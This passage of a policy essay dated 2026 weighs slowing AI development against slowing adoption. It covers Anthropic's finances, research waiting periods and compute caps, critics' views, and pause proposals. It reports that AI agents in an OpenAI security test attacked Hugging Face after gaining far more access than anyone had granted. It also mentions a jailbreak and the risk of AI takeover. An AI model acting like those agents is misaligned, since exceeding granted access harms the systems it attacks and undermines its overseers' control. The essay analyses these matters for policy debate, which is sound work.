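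Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that, about $900.9 billion, almost all on computing power and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Even if sales stayed at their current level, Anthropic would then be about $48 billion a year short.

Investors have already provided enough money to cover such a gap for some time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash at $131 billion before its share sale. The sale and a private placement brought in about $105 billion more, excluding proceeds from shares the founders sold for themselves. The table shows roughly how long the combined $236 billion would last if the company honoured all five contracts.

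| Sales compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Yearly shortfall | How long the cash would last |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $48 billion | 4.9 years |
| Down by half | $75 billion | 3.1 years |
| None | $103 billion | 2.3 years |

This crude calculation leaves out salaries and smaller contracts, which would use up the cash sooner. But payments start below the average, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September. Even with no sales, the money might last longer than the 18 months that Gan assumes for a full-speed takeoff.

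No board would want to run the company that way, but Anthropic's might protect research for longer than most. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so dissatisfied shareholders would struggle to force a change of plan. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Research would therefore probably be one of the last things it cut.

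Lower sales could have a larger effect by changing what investors expect, because investors react to news about growth. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered that estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November.

But a lower valuation does not stop a company from raising money unless the fall is very large. To raise $107 billion, a company valued at $2 trillion has to sell about 5% of itself, one valued at $1.3 trillion about 8%, and one valued at $300 billion more than a third. Anthropic raised $107 billion two weeks after the fall in technology shares, at a price above its target range. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports protests on the day of the listing and an open letter against the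 company that week, but neither prevented the sale.

Adoption affects development more over a longer period. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup what it has promised to spend. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew by only about 45% in the third. If adoption stopped growing across the economy, investors might conclude that AI companies will never recoup their spending, and no AI company would then find it easy to raise money. Development could slow abruptly after a long period in which falling sales seemed to have no effect.

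Contracts add more delay. Anthropic buys much of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay minimum amounts to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Cancelling it would remove more than a third of the yearly cost of the five deals. SpaceXAI could then use the chips itself or rent them to another developer.

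Anthropic also depends on AI sales more than some of its competitors do. Google can pay for AI research out of advertising revenue, so a fall in demand for chatbots would threaten its research budget much less than Anthropic's.

### Research gets what customers leave

Slower adoption could speed up development for a time. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for all its work, so whatever customers stop using is available for research. Suppose all its paying customers left and the company gave their 27% of the computing power to research, raising research's share from 66% to 93%. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research would go about 19% faster until money ran short.

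Losing only some customers would have a smaller effect of the same kind. That effect might not occur if the lost income forced the company to cancel chips immediately, but its cash reserves and fixed contracts make that unlikely. Someone who wants slower development therefore cannot assume that using less AI helps, at least over the next year or two.

### Waiting periods for AI research

Governments could slow development more directly by restricting how companies use AI to build AI. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. The limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much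 longer.

A company could sell a new model immediately while its own researchers kept using the previous one. This would reverse the usual order, in which staff use a model before the public does.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much delay such measures would cause.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
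|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are medians of very wide distributions. They also assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's version would apply only to significantly more capable models. A company might be able to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each below the threshold.

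The second milestone is delayed more than the first, probably because the delays compound. Once AI does most of the research, an older assistant takes longer to produce the next model, which then starts work on its own successor later.

Delaying a pretraining run achieves so little because staff keep improving algorithms and training data during the delay (an effect called overhang). Each day of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only one to two hours, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The comparison makes the 14-day wait look slightly more effective than it should, because the estimate for the wait assumes that companies apply it throughout takeoff, whereas the pretraining run is delayed only once.

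Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland thinks this is useful practice but wants much longer waits, and the AI Futures Project has elsewhere used a nine-month lag as an example. The group wants a much greater slowdown, so it has some reason to emphasise how little short delays achieve. No company has operated under a waiting period for long enough to test the forecasts.

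### Caps on research computing power

The other proposal caps the computing power companies may use for AI research and development. A cap leaves human researchers with fewer chips for experiments, while a waiting period affects only the AI models that help with research. Lifland prefers caps to rules that block a model when it reaches a certain capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Such rules depend on judging how dangerous a model is, which evaluators cannot yet do reliably.

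A cap on research computing power can still slow research less than it appears to. Under the square-root assumption, a company that cut its research computing power by 90% would initially do research at about a third of its former speed. A cap on only the share of computing power that goes to research would also weaken as the company bought more chips. With total computing power doubling every six months, a company limited to a tenth of its old share would have its original amount of research computing power again after about 20 months. A cap on the absolute amount would not weaken in this way.

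As with other limits on chips, enforcement should be fairly easy. Gan cites work suggesting that outsiders can distinguish training a model from running it. But a company also runs models when its agents do research. Regulators would have to count that use as research, or the company could continue much of its development by classifying it as something else.

### Slower development with more customers

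A cap on research frees up chips, and several pacing plans would use them to serve customers. The table compares how Gan's full-speed company would divide its computing power under three proposals. The second row uses an AI Futures Project example that sets minimum shares for customers and for published safety research.

| Plan | Customers | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
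| Full speed | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Minimum shares | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Pause, with everything serving customers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety | 45% | 0% | 55% |

Under the minimum shares, capability research would lose 90% of its computing power and customers would get over 50% more. Customers of a real company could gain more than that. Anthropic gave paying customers at most 27% of its computing power in early 2026, so a 70% minimum would give them at least 2.6 times as much. Because its customers already want more than it can supply, adoption would probably rise quickly.

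Customers and the company are more likely to accept this plan because customers get more service from existing models while they wait for better ones, and the company keeps earning money. But the plan would also lead to more of the job loss and hospital errors that some people want to prevent. Passive loss of control could also come sooner, since people would have more AI to rely on.

Gan's estimates of catastrophic risk do not include these effects, because his hazard rate does not depend on how many people use a model. The minimum shares may therefore do well in his comparison even if they increase the harms from adoption.

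Having more customers could also speed up development later, unless the limits on research stayed in place. A company that sold more AI during a slowdown would have more money for chips when the slowdown ended.

The conflict can be avoided. The pause in the last row of the table leaves customers' share of computing power unchanged. Taking the computing power for safety research from customers alone would slow adoption but not development. A regulator could slow both by taking computing power from customers as well as from capability research, or by combining a research cap with licences for risky uses. AI companies would have a financial reason to resist. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, and it would have to pay for chips that it could not use to build stronger models or serve more customers.

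## How do critics who doubt the extinction argument compare the two strategies?

Many critics of present-day AI doubt that AI will wipe out humanity and think the harm comes from its use. Using less AI may do little to slow research in the next year or two, but that hardly troubles them. If a hospital declines to buy a flawed tool, they count that as a success whether or not any company trains its next model more slowly.

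People often confuse two positions among these critics, because both reject talk of superintelligence. Some critics want workers, artists, students and public bodies to be able to refuse AI, and doubt that engineers can fix what is wrong with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly in high-stakes work even if no one tries to slow it. They want governments to prepare society for the harm that isn't prevented.

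### Harm that comes from deployment

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors rejected the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, criticized the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* for taking questionable ideas for granted and ignoring harms that were already happening.

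Their joint reply appeared on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, another of the authors. They argue that AI does harm because people and companies choose to deploy it. They criticize the letter for leaving out the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the growing power of a few companies. They also deny that society's only choice is how fast to develop AI. After a six-month pause, the same companies would be free to make the decisions they make now.

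On this view, technical mitigation can achieve only so much, because some systems do harm when they work as intended. The people the authors list as most affected by AI include women whom the authorities force to wear particular clothing. Suppose the police use cameras to enforce such a rule, and the software recognises 60 of every 100 women who break it. If engineers raise that to 90, the system does much better in tests, but the police can now punish 50% more women. The better score may also make the system look respectable enough for other cities to buy.

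These critics support some technical measures, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They also want the law to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them responsible for what their products generate. Companies would then be obliged to make their products safe, but whether anyone should use those products would remain an open question.

### Refusal, bargaining and law

Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna recommend refusal more directly in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as largely a marketing term that makes many kinds of automation look like one unstoppable technology. They encourage readers to question AI products, decline to use them and mock the sellers' claims.

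Declining to use AI can be difficult, for example at universities. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2025), Olivia Guest and colleagues complain that chatbots are built into office software that staff and students already use, so nobody on campus gets to decide whether to adopt them. They compare this with how society once embraced tobacco, and they want universities to treat rejecting AI as a valid position in teaching and research.

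An individual also needs some power to refuse AI. A student can ignore a chatbot, but a job applicant usually cannot stop an employer from using AI to screen applications. Collective action can restrict uses that individuals cannot refuse. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, recommends in *Artificial Power* (2025) that workers organise and that governments set firm legal limits on harmful uses. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and makes studios disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers.

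Gans's argument that society may have to use AI to learn about its harms is a weaker objection to some of these refusals than to others. Nobody needs a trial to discover that the dress-code cameras help to punish women, but a university that bans AI learns little about whether students could benefit from it.

Refusing to adopt AI, however, does nothing about several of the harms these critics list. The DAIR reply mentions workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's output, and artists whose work companies take for profit. Some of this damage occurs before a product has any customers, so only rules that apply to development can prevent it. A school that rejects a chatbot, for example, does not remove an artist's pictures from the training data.

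Some critics want different rules for the industry more than they want less AI. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) recommends making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, taxing their profits adequately and enforcing antitrust law. These measures are not meant to slow AI development and adoption, though they might do so by making AI more expensive.

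### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its effects to arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

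They divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns these into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads and organisations adapt to it. Narayanan gives an example from software in slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and the eventual adaptation might be software tailored to each user.

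The authors think safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That gave away the diagnosis in the test data, but it would not be available when the tool was supposed to warn the doctor.

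Habits and organisations slow the spread of new technology even where safety matters less. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Counting users can hide such delays. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of use saved about 15 minutes.

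The Census Bureau's adoption figures for health care are not enough to determine whether the critics are right, because the figures do not separate AI used for billing from AI used for diagnosis. To test the prediction, researchers would need to know how often AI affects treatment and how closely doctors check it.

The authors expect AI to spread slowly even if models improve very quickly, so disappointing models do not prove their thesis either. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood their thesis.

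Their forecast resembles the 40 to 60 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, in which a regulator has to hold companies back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to hold back partly for their own reasons and partly because of regulation, such as the official supervision of medical devices in the United States. Their forecast is therefore not a reason to abolish such rules, and they say that society must regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear.

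### Control without slowing development

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so how fast companies invent new methods is not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. They therefore see little reason to slow development.

Narayanan and Kapoor do worry that a highly capable AI system could gain too much power, and they prefer to stop it from gaining that power. They recommend giving an AI agent access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a limit. Safety researchers often assume instead that very capable systems will become powerful, and concentrate on aligning them with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of alignment as the main defence because it leaves safety decisions to the AI while it runs.

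These critics favour technical mitigation over a deliberate slowdown, but they see much of that mitigation as the job of the organisations that use AI. They expect many of these organisations to want it, since an agent that makes too many mistakes is bad for business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a poor safety culture.

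Four companies (the fourth is Tesla) are a small sample, and the example depends on regulators who could take away a licence. Nobody needed a comparable licence to run the cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. It also objects to treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority. The disagreement about control matters most for the risk of losing control of AI, because if agents can obtain access that nobody gave them, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers limited protection.

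### Resilience or restricted access

Slow diffusion also fails to protect people from criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. Thompson agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly, but argued that its dangers justified restrictions on what companies may release. They answer that the two questions are separate, because an attacker can use a new model at once, without retraining staff or redesigning an organisation.

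Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose attempts to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, which they call nonproliferation. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license each release. They fear the government would then extend these powers with each new technology.

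These critics prefer to invest in resilience. When malicious software began to spread through the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not ban computers. Powerful programs that find flaws automatically have been free for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Governments could guard against biological attacks by tracking dangerous materials and testing whether experts can use AI to make dangerous compounds.

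Restricted access and resilience can support each other. To take invented numbers, suppose hospital software has 1,000 serious flaws that a new model could find, and restricting access to the model gives defenders four months with it before criminals get an equally good one. If defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, about 656 are left when the criminals catch up. Doubling the repair rate to 20% leaves about 410, and doubling the head start to eight months leaves about 430. If defenders repair nothing, all 1,000 remain however long the head start lasts.

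Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in giving defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. They call the project important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small public agencies also need help. They think testing models before release could also be worthwhile if it gives defenders more time.

These critics object to "extraordinary" interventions, meaning measures that act on expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 arguably had all three, since the government acted on a jailbreak and the attacks it might make possible, ordinary customers lost access, and the order came from an executive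 agency. OpenAI's pauses in training were not interventions of this kind, because the company imposed them on itself.

The authors acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice. It requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and the US federal government is bad at organising this. Imposing restrictions on a few AI companies is much easier. Government could therefore end up with neither approach if it rejects restrictions in favour of resilience and then fails to pay for it.

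The legal review site Jotwell notes that this argument does not extend to laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes, job losses and environmental damage. Someone can therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation and still support the strict limits on use that "Stochastic Parrots" might favor.

### What the economists and Davenport want to slow

On 13 July 2026, economists who worried about jobs issued a statement that avoided choosing between the two strategies. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when it appeared. Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000.

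The statement, only a few sentences long, warns that AI may become radically more powerful within 10 years and transform the economy much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. It mentions large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. It calls for research, incentives, "guardrails" and institutions to steer AI so that it complements people. It does not call for slowing development, release or adoption.

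This vagueness helped it attract signatures from people with very different views. Newsday (2026) reports that the signatories included some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its length also makes it hard to tell what any one signatory wants. Acemoglu, for example, wants AI research redirected away from artificial general intelligence, which he calls an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. He also told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

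The signatories appear to expect faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them only a few years. If he is right, slower adoption would be valuable because it would give workers time to adjust, but they will have much of that time anyway if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

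Some economists objected even to steering. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote that policymakers should not act before they know what they are doing, and that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, doubts that technologists can design AI to have particular effects on jobs, since they failed to predict the effects of the last round. He also asks who would do the steering. His doubts apply less to workplace bargaining, because a union can judge a tool after its members have seen what it does.

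Davenport, who had long seen no serious reason to worry about AI development, changed his mind in 2026. He now wants fewer new data centres, a new model every few months instead of "every day", and more attention to testing and guardrails. Building fewer data centres would limit both research and customers' use of AI, while testing and guardrails are technical mitigation. He does not say whether companies should train models less often or only release them less often.

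He also recommends software that makes people less dependent on AI, such as a tutor that guides a student through a mathematics problem line by line. Such software changes how people rely on AI without requiring them to use it less. Davenport also cites a later letter, signed by 1,100 AI leaders and professionals, that calls for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Unlike the economists' statement, the letter explicitly addresses the speed of development.

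### Harm that no customer can refuse

Safety researchers can reply to all these critics that some harm happens before an AI system is adopted, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Neither refusing to use AI nor slowing its diffusion would have prevented that attack. A boycott large enough to threaten development might also take years to work, because companies like Anthropic have already raised so much money.

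The attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risk comes mainly from deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company's internal tests. And it shows how hard their preferred controls can be to apply, since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but they gained far more access than anyone had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on government intervention does not address the attack because it appeared two months earlier.

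Other parts of the critics' case are stronger. OpenAI chose to run the test without the usual filters, and its staff decided not to stop it after an alert. Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors insist that responsibility lies with a system's builders, not the system, and that principle applies here whether or not AI could wipe out humanity. Better defences at Hugging Face might also have stopped the agents, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience.

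The law could cover AI development as well as use, though existing rules are poorly suited to incidents during development. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the European duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that cases like the Hugging Face attack could go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. Critics who want companies to answer for deployed products would have to extend that demand to models still in testing.

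### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

Many critics also object that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people AI is harming now, and that this suits technology companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. The answer depends partly on whether concern about one reduces concern about the other.

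Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several risks. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If such headlines distract people from present harms, the numbers should be negative.

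| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1–5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance once the researchers correct for the number of hypotheses they tested, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Only the increase of 0.18 in the first experiment remains clearly significant after the correction. Participants in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

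This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about present harms. But reading five headlines is very different from seeing years of news coverage. The experiments also did not examine how governments and charities spend their money, so *Nature* could still be right about governments even if it is wrong about readers.

Evidence about institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the claim that discussing extinction distracts from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside the discussion. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as unsettled. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented social and environmental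 harms less visible.

Attention to AI's present harms can grow even if concern about catastrophic risks is crowding some of it out. Suppose an agency raises its budget for studying discrimination by AI from $10 million to $15 million, and starts a $30 million programme on catastrophic risks. Research on discrimination has grown, but it might have received $25 million without the new programme. Or perhaps only fear of catastrophe persuaded the government to spend the extra money, in which case research on discrimination lost nothing and may even have gained. To find out which happened, researchers would have to study how particular agencies and donors made their decisions.

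Some measures would serve both groups without dividing a budget between them. Narayanan and Kapoor say people on either side of their dispute with Thompson can support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete US federal action on any of these. Distraction by distant risks is a poor explanation for the inaction, since people worried about those risks wanted these policies too.

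## Why do researchers who fear losing control of AI disagree about slowing down?

Many people who fear losing control of AI now want companies to develop it more slowly, which few of them were asking for five years ago. They disagree about how much slower, whether to stop altogether, and what safety researchers could do with the extra time. The main plans concern development, so none would require hospitals or schools to use existing AI less.

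### From neglected idea to common demand

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, described the earlier attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). People around her had spent about 15 years trying to design a superintelligence good enough to stop a dangerous one. When that began to look too hard, they still would not consider trying to stop people from building the dangerous one, because too many people would have to cooperate. Grace saw a double standard in how her colleagues enthusiastically took on huge technical problems but treated political problems of perhaps similar size as reasons not to try.

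She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved serious thought before anyone rejected it. She used "slowing down" to mean cutting funds for AI, moving researchers to safer projects, or halting some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe. The table lists the main reasons people gave her for dismissing the idea, some of which she took from the blogger Scott Alexander.

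| Reason for dismissing a slowdown | Grace's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop a valuable technology | People already hold back many, including human cloning and geoengineering |
| Less careful countries or companies would win the race | If AI is dangerous enough, winning is no prize |
| The whole world would have to coordinate | Much coordination needs no treaty; hardly anyone eats sand, because nobody gains by it |
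| It would betray AI researchers, whose goodwill matters for safety | Many of them also fear AI, and none has a right to endanger everyone |
| Ordinary people would never understand the danger | Strangers she talked to, including taxi drivers, were often worried already |

Grace's comparison between avoiding advanced AI and not eating sand is weak, because some people expect to get rich from AI. It works only if almost everyone comes to see advanced AI as a danger to themselves. In case they don't, Grace suggests other ways to slow AI, such as social stigma, or similar laws that spread from country to country without a central agreement.

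Her reply about races is stronger. She imagines two players who each choose whether to build AI, which costs 1 unit. If either builds, there is a chance *p* that the world is destroyed and both lose 10. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. A player who builds alone therefore gets 9 − 20*p* on average, compared with 0 if neither builds. If the other player builds, a player gets −1 − 10*p* on average by building too and −10 by staying out.

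Grace considers the case where *p* is 50%, in which each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Under her payoffs, each player should build regardless of the other's choice if *p* is below 45%, and neither should ever build if it is above 90%. She stresses that the numbers are invented and that extinction would be a far greater loss than her game assumes. If the loss were 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. The median AI researcher in the surveys she cites put the risk of extinction at 5–10%, a range that includes that threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about whether there is a race at all.

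In another of her models, one player's rival puts all its effort into speed and none into safety, and unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The player still does best to put all its effort into safety and let the rival finish first, because half of any safety research also protects the rival's AI.

In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a six-month pause. The signatories wanted companies to use the time to develop shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to pause. No frontier company agreed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely. Grace had earlier cited him as worrying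 that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading companies.

Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, made the opposite case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause would increase the danger because alignment researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, unused computing power would build up, and AI research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

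Belrose was also more hopeful about alignment than most people who wanted a pause. She argued that a neural network is a "white box" because its developers can read and change every number in it, which nobody can do with a human brain. That is an advantage, but reading a number is much easier than working out what it does.

By 2026, demands to slow down were also coming from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might stop competitors from agreeing to one. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Shapira reports in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies have signed it. The letter is probably the one on pacing automated AI development that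 Davenport cites.

In September, the columnist Ezra Klein called in *The New York Times* for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The campaign group PauseAI UK announced a London march against AI extinction for 21 November. A week after the march date, Herd and cousin_it wrote in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that substantial money and effort were already going into both strategies. The two writers had started with different views and privately revised their statements until they agreed on many points.

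Forecasts had also changed. In November, after a METR report on how fast AI was accelerating its own development, Kokotajlo adopted a baseline scenario in which AI progress explodes in 2027. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz reports both statements in *AI #194*. He thinks people changed their forecasts too much, but agrees there is a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027.

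### Plans that begin with a halt

MIRI was one of the first organisations to study alignment. In 2024 it moved most of its effort to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable AI.

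The members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. They would track AI chips and check what people used them for. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating on the agreement harder to detect. Safe existing AI would stay available, so even this plan, the strictest of them, would leave most adoption alone. MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that the agreement would work if governments adopted it then, but that better algorithms could weaken it. They also accepted that the political will did not exist.

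The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research and development before negotiating with other countries. Lifland, who works there, wants the pause to begin as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then push hard for an international slowdown, either on MIRI's terms or on those of the project's own Plan A. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead, while the United States looked for ways to slow China.

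Pausing first would risk the United States' lead over China, which CAISI estimated at eight months. If the United States paused for six months of talks that failed, and Chinese companies kept up their pace, it would be about two months ahead and have little room to go slowly. The risk is easier to justify if a pause makes an agreement more likely, but nobody has tried one.

### Why Amodei wants pacing without a pause

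Amodei, who runs one of the companies that a halt would stop, gives two reasons in his September essay for changing his mind about speed. The first is that since about the summer, AI has been helping to build its successors much faster than before. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed him what a group of misaligned agents can do together. He proposes that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

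In his November essay, Amodei opposes a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that people can build it safely. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train models, how well they understand their inner workings, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the idea that the odds are fixed. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

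He also defends taking part in the race. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

Amodei opposes a pause, but his legislative proposals would let authorities block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A government could therefore stop a particular project under his plan, but development would otherwise continue, whereas MIRI's plan would stop it by default.

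Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. It will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue.

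Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that no outsider can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The company announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and it kept releasing products on schedule. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic lost much of "a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, which, if true, means the company has at least once given up a competitive advantage for caution.

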